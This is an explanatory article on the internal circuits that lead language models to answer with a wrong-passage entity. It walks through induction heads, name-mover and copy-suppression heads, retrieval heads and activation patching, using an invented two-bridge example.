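# How Language Models Come to Answer with an Entity from the Wrong Passage: Evidence from Their Internal Circuits

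## The error and the parts of the model involved

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. People often use one to answer questions using documents that they or a search system put in the prompt before the question. When the documents cover similar subjects, the model sometimes answers with a name, date or place that is of the right type and appears in the prompt but belongs to a different subject.

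In an example prompt, passage A reads "The designer of the Halden Bridge was Moe", and passage B reads "The designer of the Varden Bridge was Dahl". The question is who designed the Varden Bridge, and the model answers "Moe". Moe and Dahl are the candidate entities, the items in the prompt that are of the type the question asks for. Dahl is the correct answer, called the gold answer, and Moe is the distractor, the wrong candidate that competes with it. Both bridges are fictitious, so the model has no stored facts about them and can get the answer only from the passages.

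Models make similar errors on ordinary questions. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-3B received a passage containing the answer and still named Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*. Wrong entities taken from the supplied passage made up 8% of that model's failures, while 73% were answers that had little to do with the passage. The Neeson error may not have come from the passage, though, because he starred in the film and the model may well have learned that association in training. The invented bridges avoid this problem because a model can't have learned about them in training.

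### Errors that look alike

When a prompt mentions real places, a model can answer from what it memorized in training instead of from the text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. A model that answers "Warsaw" is giving the memorized answer. Larger models tended to do this more often, but the rate could change greatly with the wording of the question, by as much as 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B.

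A model can also invent a name, answering "Lund" when "Lund" appears in neither passage. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts "Newton" as a wrong name when the prompt contains "Einstein". Each prompt in that paper contains only one person's name, so a wrong name in the output must have come from outside the prompt, whereas "Moe" was in the prompt.

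Contradiction between passages is a separate problem. Suppose a third passage named Berg as the designer of the Varden Bridge. Accurate lookup would then find both Dahl and Berg, and the model would have to weigh one source against the other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on such material, and the best reached 61.5% accuracy when one piece of evidence was misinformation. Passages A and B, however, are compatible. Fouilhé and colleagues use a taxonomy from earlier work that divides knowledge conflicts into context against memory, context against context, and memory against itself. The Moe error fits none of these categories because nothing in it conflicts.

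The distinction matters because many circuit studies, which trace a behaviour to particular components of a model, examine one of these related errors. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) surveys several of these studies. Some tie the choice between prompt and memory to a few attention heads, and another ties it to a single direction in one layer that can be adjusted to favour either source. Adjusting it towards the prompt may not help with the bridges, because Moe and Dahl are both in the prompt and the change favours both.

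Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, come closer to the bridge error. Each prompt lists eight pairs of a noun and an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a request for the action word paired with one of the nouns. They draw new pairs for every trial, so the models cannot answer from memory. Fourteen of their sixteen models, all small by current standards, got between 63 and 178 of 200 test questions wrong, whereas Qwen2.5-14B was right on 97.9% of trials. These mistakes are still not quite the bridge error, since the scoring covers a pool of 25 action words and a wrong answer may not be one of the eight in the prompt.

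### Tokens, layers and logits

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, let "Moe" and "Dahl" be one token each. Every token position starts out with a vector of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is its value at some position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\ldots),$$

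where $F_\ell$ stands for whatever layer $\ell$ computes from the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer has written stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

Each layer consists of a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately, and attention heads, which are the only components that carry information between positions. "Dahl" is in passage B, but the model produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, so a head or a chain of heads must carry the name there. GPT-2 small, in which researchers have mapped many circuits, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads.

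After the last layer the model compares the final position's residual stream with a stored vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. As *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) sets it out, the result is a dot product,

$$\text{logit}(t) = h_L \cdot u_t,$$

leaving aside a rescaling step that most models apply first. The logit is the raw score of a possible next token. A function called softmax turns all the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

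### How a head matches and copies

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ when a head receives it. The head multiplies $x_i$, at the position where it will write, by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q_i$. It multiplies every $x_j$ up to and including that position by $W_K$ to get a key $k_j$, and by $W_V$ to get a value $v_j$. Its output at position $i$ is then

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

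Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range.

The left-hand formula describes the matching, in which the query and key together set the attention weights $A_{ij}$, or how much the head reads from each earlier position. The right-hand formula describes the copying, in which the value and output matrices determine what the head takes from those positions and how it writes it into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A head that attends entirely to "Dahl" could raise the logit of "Dahl", lower it, or leave it unchanged. The attention weights are also easier to inspect, as *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out, because anyone can plot them, whereas the value is a dense vector whose coordinates have no obvious meaning.

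Suppose an attention head at the last position gives the token "Dahl" a score of 3 and "Moe" a score of 2, and all other tokens are negligible. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the head copies what it attends to, it promotes both names, but Dahl more strongly. Softmax never yields a weight of exactly zero, so the distractor nearly always gets some share, and the answer depends on how these shares add up over many heads.

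### The margin

The quantity that records the outcome is the margin, the gold answer's logit minus the distractor's:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{Dahl}) - \text{logit}(\text{Moe}).$$

If Dahl has a logit of 14.2 and Moe has 15.0, the margin is −0.8, and Moe is $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times as probable as Dahl. For comparison, *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports an average margin of +3.73 for GPT-2 small on sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names, and should be completed with the other. A margin of that size makes the right name about 42 times as probable as the wrong one.

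Each logit is a dot product with a sum, so the margin is also a sum, apart from the rescaling step. A total of −0.8 might consist of +1.1 from heads that copied Dahl and −1.9 from heads that copied Moe. Probabilities do not add up in this way. If one more head raised Dahl's logit by 1, the margin would rise to +0.2, and Dahl's share of the two names' combined probability would rise from 31% to 55%. Starting from a margin of +5, the same contribution would raise that share only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the margin, which they call the logit difference, largely for this reason. Components that raise every name's logit equally, such as those that detect only that a name should come next, also leave the margin unchanged.

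### Tools for looking inside

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and lets the rest of the model run. This tests whether the model needs the component for a given behaviour. If removing a head moved the bridge margin from −0.8 to +0.5, the head was pushing the answer towards Moe, directly or through later components. This inference can mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe, because damage that flattens the model's output also raises a negative margin towards zero. An experimenter who starts from a wrong answer should therefore check whether Dahl's logit rose or Moe's only fell. An ablation that changes nothing is also weak evidence that the component plays no part, because other components may make up for the loss.

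An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It answers which states carry the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs. Here the clean run could ask about the Varden Bridge and give a margin of +2. The corrupted run has the same passages, asks about the Halden Bridge and gives −2. The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single head's output taken from the clean run, and gives, say, +1. That head has restored

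$$\frac{1-(-2)}{2-(-2)} = 0.75$$

of the difference. The result concerns which bridge the question names and nothing else, because the prompts differ in nothing else. To find where the model holds the designers' names, one would exchange those and keep the question fixed. Direction matters too. Clean states in a corrupted run show what suffices to restore an answer, and corrupted states in a clean run show what the answer needs. If either of two heads would do, corrupting one of them has no effect. The way of corrupting the prompt can change the picture as well: in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found peaks two to five times higher when they added random noise to the key words than when they substituted similar words.

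The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step to the residual stream of a middle layer, as though that layer were the last. It shows at which layer a candidate answer takes the lead, at least in a form the output step could use. Fouilhé and colleagues applied it to the memorized and the stated capital and found that, in every model family they tried, the two separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says the method often yields gibberish in early layers because the stream is not yet in the output's format. A middle layer may therefore hold "Dahl" even when the lens shows no trace of it.

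A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's internal state, which tests whether the information is present in readable form. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained probes to name the correct action word from the residual stream at the end of the question, then looked only at trials the model had got wrong. Median probe accuracy was 0.29, compared with 0.125 for guessing among the eight words in the prompt, and it reached 0.65 in one model, OPT-1.3B. When they kept the list fixed and asked about a different noun, the probe's answer generally changed to match, so the probe was not just detecting which words were present. These averages do not identify the trials on which the model's internal state contained the right answer. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. Munigety found features, or directions in the internal state, that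 responded strongly to particular names in GPT-2 small, but when fifteen of them were removed at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly.

### Where the wrong candidate can win

The error could begin while the model is still reading the passages. It has to link Dahl to Varden and Moe to Halden, and such a link is called a binding. If the links are missing or swapped, later layers cannot rely on them to find the right entity. This may happen in the weakest models that Ravulapalli and colleagues studied, since the probe did little better than guessing on those models' wrong trials. However, the result would look the same if the links were present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

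Even when the bindings are intact, the model must use the question to find the right one. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) splits answering into finding the relevant fact and then reading off its content. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the model may search by the order in which the facts appeared, by the name in the question, or by a pointer to the answer itself. If the search ends at Halden, later heads will accurately copy Moe. Passages with identical form make this error more likely. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested several kinds of distractor. On Claude Sonnet 4, only sentences with the same format and a different entity had a clear effect, and on GPT-4.1 no distractor did.

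Copying can fail separately from matching, and in an experiment by He and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, the same intervention produced both failures. They stopped the surrounding words from attending to a name but left the last position free to do so. Almost half the outputs were then other forms of the same name, such as "George" for "Orwell", which means the model found the right source but copied it inexactly. In two of their five prompt templates, however, the late layers' attention to the name dropped sharply and many answers were wrong. Restoring that attention corrected nearly all of these answers, so the fault there was in matching. When the prompt contains two candidates, heads can also copy from different passages at once. The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and promote the token that followed it.

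Later components can still change the answer by altering the logits after the copying is done. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some circuits contain heads that consistently work against the correct answer, so disrupting them improves performance. If such a head lowered Dahl's logit by 1.3 and left Moe's unchanged, a margin of +0.5 would become −0.8, and the model would answer "Moe" even though binding, matching and copying had all favoured Dahl.

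## Copying circuits first mapped in small models

Induction heads are the best understood heads that copy from a prompt. Elhage and colleagues first described them in 2021, in models with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. Olsson and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that an induction head can continue a repeated sequence whatever tokens it contains, so it does not rely on a memorized table of common word pairs and can copy an invented designer's name as easily as a real one.

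### The induction circuit step by step

The copying circuit needs two heads in different layers, so one-layer models do not have it. If a prompt contains "designed by Dahl" and ends with "designed by", the circuit can copy "Dahl" as the next word.

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The residual stream at "Dahl" then encodes both the current token, "Dahl", and the previous one, "by".

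In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this enriched stream, so the key at "Dahl" reflects the preceding word, "by". The query at the end of the prompt also reflects "by", the current token, so it matches that key and the head attends to "Dahl". The head's value and output matrices then raise the logit of "Dahl". Without the previous-token head, the query could match only the earlier "by", the token before the name.

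Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour so that the definition would also work in models too large for this kind of analysis. In their test, the model reads a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if, at a token in the second copy, it attends to the token that followed it in the first copy (prefix matching) and its output raises that following token's logit (copying).

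The evidence for this account is stronger in small models than in large ones. In small attention-only models, researchers can trace the algorithm down to the weight matrices, and removing the induction heads sharply reduces the model's ability to predict later text from earlier text. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, such as induction heads forming early in training at the same point where the models' use of context suddenly improved.

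Later experiments supplied some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on artificial token sequences whose structure the models had to infer from the prompt. When all induction heads were set to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

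### Two names after the same words

Suppose the two bridge passages and the end of the prompt read "The Halden Bridge was designed by Moe. The Varden Bridge was designed by Dahl. The Varden Bridge was designed by".

An induction head that matches only one token cannot separate the two names, because "by" precedes both. The keys at "Moe" and "Dahl" match the query equally well, so each name gets half of the attention. The head then raises both logits by about the same amount, which leaves the margin between them roughly unchanged. Matching up to four tokens does not help, because "Bridge was designed by" also precedes both names. The passages differ only at the fifth token back, where one has "Halden" and the other has "Varden".

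To separate the names, both the key at "Dahl" and the query at the end of the prompt must therefore contain "Varden". If that match added 2 to Dahl's attention score, the weights would change from 0.50 each to 0.88 for Dahl and 0.12 for Moe. Olsson and colleagues' definition allows this, since it lets a head match on recent tokens as well as the current one.

They also suggest that large models have a looser version of the circuit, which matches tokens that are similar but not identical. This could help when the question and the passage use different words. It could also hurt here, because "Halden" and "Varden" are both invented bridge names, and a head that matches them would make "Moe" a more likely answer.

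### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the first detailed circuit for choosing between two names. The study used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, and sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

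To find the circuit they used path patching, a form of interchange intervention that lets the inserted state influence only chosen later components. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only the logits, or only the queries of certain later heads. Working backwards from the logits, they arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are these:

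1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Two induction heads do the same job by attending to the token just after the first "John".
2. At the end of the sentence, four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. What they write changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John".
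3. Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to the remaining name and copy it. On average, 0.59 of their attention falls on "Mary".

The inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them with prompts in which the signals conflicted, and the position signal had the larger effect.

Name movers copy almost any name they attend to. In a simulation of full attention to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The choice between Mary and John therefore happens before the copying, in the queries. If the inhibition failed, the same heads would copy "John" just as reliably. The circuit also contains heads that lower the right answer's score and backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing.

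Because the circuit relies on repetition, Wang and colleagues tried to break it by repeating the right name as well. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The average margin dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. With a control sentence about John, it did so in only 0.4%. The researchers had predicted this wrong-candidate error from the circuit, but they did not fully explain it. The inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the sentences used to map the circuit.

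The rule itself does not solve the bridge problem. GPT-2 small picks Mary by excluding the name that occurs twice, but Moe and Dahl occur once each. The rule therefore excludes neither, and the model still has to match each designer to the right bridge.

The map is also incomplete. Run on its own, the circuit reproduces 87% of the full model's margin. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09 in the margin, so other parts of the model must contribute. Wang and colleagues did not work out the role of the feed-forward networks. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a few heads with a strong direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

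The main result for GPT-2 small has held up. In 2026, Munigety found the same three name movers. Inserting the strongest name mover's output restored the entire difference between the clean and corrupted runs on the standard prompts, and 96% of it on reworded prompts.

### Earlier context in the key

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of two answers that follow the same word. Its example, "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", has the same form as the bridge passages. The paper divides the induction circuit into carrying, matching and copying. Carrying brings earlier words to the position of the answer, as a previous-token head does. Much of the work uses hybrid models, in which some layers pass information only locally or through a running memory and others attend to the whole text. This division of layers makes it easier to see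 which layers prepare the keys and which read them.

One experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-4B, a released model, depends on carrying. Disrupting the carried information at the position of the right answer lowered the margin by 1.44. Restoring only the key at that position, in the next attention layer, raised it by 1.42. Restoring the value, the query or a key elsewhere recovered much less. So a current model with billions of parameters finds its source in much the same way as the two-layer models did. However, these prompts required only a match on the preceding word, not the use of earlier context to separate two candidates.

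Cheng and colleagues studied that harder case in a small, purpose-built model, with one local layer to prepare the keys and one global layer to read them. Two records had the same cue word, or cue words of the same category, and differed only in a person's name further back. If the local layer could not reach the name, swapping the two names changed the right answer but none of the keys, values or queries that the global layer received, so the model had to get either the original or the swapped prompt wrong. Its measured accuracy followed this limit.

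When the name was within reach, cutting the model's connection to it mostly led the model to choose the wrong record from the right category. Cutting the connection to the cue word instead mostly led to answers from another category. After the name had been cut off, restoring the original keys brought back the right answer, but restoring the values did not. This is a small-scale example of the bridge error, and here the error arises in matching.

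In models that pass information through short local windows, one can calculate how far back a key can reach. A stack of $L$ such layers, each covering $W$ tokens including the current one, can bring in context from at most

$$R = L(W-1)$$

tokens back. Three layers with a window of two reach three tokens, too few to bring "Varden" to "Dahl" five positions later. With a window of four they reach nine. The limit applies only to the layers before the first global one, and an ordinary transformer has no such limit because every layer can attend to all earlier positions.

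Even when the model can reach the distinguishing word, it may not have learned to use it. For two candidates, Cheng and colleagues measured the total attention on both and the share of it that went to the right one:

$$P = A_{\text{gold}} + A_{\text{distractor}}, \qquad R_{\text{in}} = \frac{A_{\text{gold}}}{P}.$$

Early in training, $P$, the attention to the candidates as a group, rose quickly while $R_{\text{in}}$ stayed at chance. The model began to favour the right candidate only after $P$ had levelled off. In the trained model, swapping just the earlier context left $P$ unchanged but reversed the preference and turned the margin negative. High $P$ is therefore weak evidence that the model will choose the right candidate.

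A further experiment separated the effect of competing records from that of prompt length. The researchers retrained only the embeddings of the cue words, so that a model treated words such as "pleasant" and "wonderful" as equivalent cues. Adding records with similar cues and different answers then lowered accuracy, even though one record still matched the question's word exactly. Adding records with unrelated cues, or with similar cues and the same answer, did not. A longer prompt made little difference when the number of conflicting records stayed the same. Moving the keys of the conflicting records into a clean prompt reproduced the failure, but moving their values did not. These results come from small models and artificial records, but they suggest that the number of similar passages in a long prompt may matter more than the number of tokens.

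### Matching a condition instead of a word

A question often states a condition without repeating the passage's wording. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of objects followed by a request, such as finding the fruit. A small set of heads in the middle layers, which they call filter heads, attended from the last token to the item that met the condition.

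To see what the queries contained, the researchers copied them from a prompt that asked for a fruit into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle. In 86.3% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list above the other items. When they also swapped the keys of that fruit and an unrelated object, the model chose the unrelated object 78.3% of the time. So the queries encode the condition and the keys encode the meaning of each item. Ordinary induction heads scored zero on the same query-copying test, which suggests that the model finds the fruit through a mechanism other than literal pattern completion.

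The model also needs these heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked 79 of them, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, from bringing any list item to the last token. On prompts the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they blocked the same number of random heads.

Copying the queries had almost no effect when the question came before the list. In that order, the model mostly marked each item as a match or a non-match while reading it, then retrieved the marked item at the end. When the researchers planted the mark on a third item, the model chose that item, even though it met neither the original condition nor the copied one. The same wrong answer could therefore come from a bad query or a bad mark, depending on the order of the prompt.

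Filter heads worked best on properties that the model already associates with an item, such as an object's category (86.3%) or a person's profession (83.6%). They hardly worked for rhymes (4.1%). Dahl's connection with the Varden Bridge appears only in passage B, so a filter head could use it to select him only if earlier layers had already added information about the bridge to the representation of his name.

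### Retrieval heads and long prompts

Studies of long prompts often use a broader class of copying heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced retrieval heads, using a test in which a short passage with the answer, the needle, sits among many irrelevant passages. A head copies an answer token if, while the model generates that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the fraction of the answer that the head copies in this way. In the notation of *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), it is

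$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|},$$

where $a$ is the set of answer tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies three tokens of a four-token answer scores 0.75.

A head earns a high score by copying from the needle when the other passages are irrelevant, so the score does not test whether the head can choose between two plausible sources. A head that attends to "Moe" while the model writes "Moe" is doing the same thing that earns it a high score. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* points out that the score may also miss heads that find relevant text without copying it word for word.

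Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such heads differently in *HeadMem*. They had each model read a question on its own and measured how strongly each head's queries matched the answer's position in a long text. They kept the top 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and ran the classic induction test, which shows the model 200 random tokens twice. A head's induction score is its average attention, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. The selected heads averaged 0.195, against 0.023 for the others.

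In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the selected heads scored 0.009, below the 0.039 of the remaining heads. They attended instead to the earlier occurrence of the same token. In the bridge question, a match on "Varden" would lead the Llama heads to "Bridge" in the passage and the Qwen heads to "Varden". Either set of heads would find the right sentence, but the model would still need other steps to reach "Dahl".

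Ma and colleagues then set the output of the 16 Llama heads to zero while the model answered questions on texts of 32,000 tokens, and the score fell from 82.5 to 54.4. Zeroing random sets of 16 heads from the same layers usually did much less damage, with a median score of 79.3, though three of the 23 sets were at least as harmful. The five most harmful random sets all contained one of two particular heads in layer 8, and removing just one of those two heads lowered the score by 16.9 points. The selected heads clearly matter for reading long prompts, but so do others. Because the score counts correct answers, this test cannot establish whether the model gave a competing name or failed in some other way, or whether these heads cause errors when left intact.

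Another of their measurements comes closer to measuring competition between candidate answers. They used the heads' attention to select 2,048 tokens for each question. In one task, the text contained eight facts written from a single template, and the selection for each question always contained the answers to all eight questions. A selection that large can include several candidates without showing which one the model would choose. For questions about ordinary encyclopedia paragraphs, the selection again always contained the right answer, but it contained another question's answer only 24% of the time, about as often as a random selection would.

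## Heads that suppress copied tokens, and later heads that compensate

The heads described so far raise the logit of the token they copy. GPT-2 small also has a few heads that attend to a token in the prompt and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues found two of them, head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7) and head 10 of layer 11 (L11H10), while mapping the circuit that chooses between Mary and John. Both attended to the names much as the name movers did, but wrote in the opposite direction. Since most of that attention went to Mary, the right answer, these negative heads lowered Mary's logit.

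Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads limit the loss from confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) then worked out in *Copy Suppression* what L10H7 does on ordinary web text.

### Copy suppression step by step

The mechanism has three steps. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
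2. At the last position, L10H7's query reflects that prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

An induction head's query reflects the most recent words of the text. L10H7's query reflects the answer that earlier layers are already promoting.

McDougall and colleagues checked the second step on the Mary and John sentences. They replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with the name movers' output on a sentence about three unrelated names. L10H7 then attended to Mary only 0.08 more than to John, and L11H10 only 0.0006 more. The negative heads had attended more to Mary because the name movers were promoting that name.

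They also tested the second step on the model's weights. They set the query to the pure prediction of a single token and compared it with the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. This test is idealized, because a real query contains more than one prediction. When they computed the head's attention on real text using only the predicted tokens, they recovered only 25% of its effect, or 61% after adding related word forms and a correction for each token.

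For the third step, they calculated what L10H7 would output if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.2% for tokens that received a large share of the head's attention.

These two percentages describe what the head can do, not how much of its work consists of copy suppression. To measure that, the researchers removed everything else. They kept only the part of the output that lowers an attended token's own logit, and only for the tokens in the text that earlier layers predicted most strongly. They then compared the model's output probabilities with the normal ones:

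$$\text{effect kept} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{full}}$ is the average change in the output when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced by its average, and $D_{\text{partial}}$ is the change when copy suppression is left in place. Both are KL divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result was 76.9%. When the effect was measured by the size of the change in prediction error on each token, the same procedure kept only 45% of it. Copy suppression is therefore L10H7's main role, but it explains some of the head's effects much better than others.

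### Correcting a wrong copy or weakening a right one

Suppose the earlier layers of a model with such a head have promoted Moe slightly more than Dahl, leaving the margin at −0.5. The head attends mostly to "Moe" and lowers Moe's logit by 0.9 and Dahl's by 0.1. This raises the margin by 0.8 to +0.3, so the model answers "Dahl".

If the earlier layers have correctly favoured Dahl by 0.5, the same amounts apply in reverse, so Dahl's margin falls to −0.3 and the model answers "Moe". None of the three steps depends on which bridge the question names, so the head would suppress correct and incorrect copies alike.

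Both directions have some experimental support, but neither experiment used passages. In one of McDougall and colleagues' examples, a text about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords led GPT-2 small to predict "Adobe" again. L10H7 lowered that prediction and so made the correct word, "passwords", more likely. In the Mary and John sentences, the negative heads weakened the right answer. Disrupting either head's direct contribution raised the margin, but the suppression was too weak to change the model's top prediction. The claim that a suppressor can switch the model's answer from the right one to the distractor is therefore an inference from the mechanism.

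On web text, L10H7 made the actual next token less likely almost as often as more likely, though it helped on average. Most heads in the last three layers, not just suppressors, had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

The error that Dahiya and Blondin (2026) study in *Copying Before Suppression* is closer to the bridge error, because the model copies the wrong one of two names. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, on sentences of the Mary and John type. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, even though its general ability to predict text was improving.

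At that stage, some heads were already copying names. The researchers selected the heads that favoured the wrong answer and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name. This raised the margin by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model. When they instead changed the name at its first mention, where these heads read it, the heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name.

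The head that suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model was almost inactive at this point, with less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention. Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained version of this head into the early model, and did the same at two larger sizes. This recovered 35% to 68% of the margin's total improvement by the end of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, the average margin rose from −0.75 to +3.79, so even 35% of that gain would make it positive.

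This is good evidence that one suppressing head can do much to correct a model that copies the wrong name. It is less certain to be relevant to the bridges, because a head that suppresses any repeated name would produce the same improvement, and Moe is not repeated.

### Evidence from other and newer models

None of these studies looked for suppression heads in a model that had to choose between names from several passages. There is some evidence that copy suppression exists outside GPT-2 small. When McDougall and colleagues ran their query test on every head in GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out were among the model's three most negative on the two-name task. The researchers also found weaker instances of copy suppression in Pythia.

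A head can suppress a copied token without responding to the copy. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), small models trained to sort lists developed suppressing heads that ran in parallel with the copying heads. The suppressing heads could not receive the copying heads' output, so they could not react to a particular mistake. They slightly adjusted the result of the dominant copying head.

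The most direct claim of late suppression in more recent language models comes from a character-counting task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. Yet in most layers, probes could recover the correct count from the internal state at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy, including when the model answered wrongly.

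They used the logit lens to follow the gap between two probabilities through the layers:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

When the models answered wrongly, the gap grew late in the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points and its feed-forward network about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward network added about 7.5 points and the attention heads almost nothing. Datta and colleagues describe this as suppression of the correct answer and found similar patterns in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

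A wider gap between the wrong and right answers does not by itself show suppression. If a layer raises the wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.50 and leaves the right one at 0.30, the gap still grows by 0.10. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly everything, and its last layer strongly promoted that default answer, which could account for much of the increase in the gap. An interchange intervention gives better evidence of a component that works against the right count. When the researchers copied the output of one last-layer head from a clean run into a corrupted run, the correct answer's lead fell by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs.

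Probes were also less accurate at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, than at the end of the word, so some of the information did not reach that last position. The prompt does not contain the answer as a token, so a copy-suppression head has no earlier copy to attend to. The study therefore shows that a model can encode the right answer and still lose it late in its computation, but not that copy suppression is the cause.

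A model can also make an answer less likely by retrieving it less strongly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models repeated their original answer, such as "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. The researchers then studied cases where the model answered correctly, using four models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Certain middle-layer heads attended less to "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid", while feed-forward neurons promoted another city. When the researchers restored the output from that attention, the models' preference for the original answer increased.

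Yoon and colleagues used questions on factual recall, logical reasoning and images, but the same ambiguity arises with the bridges. A low logit for "Dahl" could mean that the copying heads hardly attended to passage B, or that they copied the name and a later head suppressed it. Telling these apart would require checking whether any head attends to "Dahl" and lowers its logit.

### What happens when researchers remove a copying head

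When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the margin between Mary and John fell by only 5%. Later heads had changed their output and made up for most of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Two kinds of head contribute to the margin's recovery. Negative heads attend to a name because the name movers promote it, so without the name movers they attend to Mary less and lower the logit for Mary less. The name movers' output normally reduces backup heads' attention to Mary. When that output is missing, backup heads attend to Mary more and copy the name themselves.

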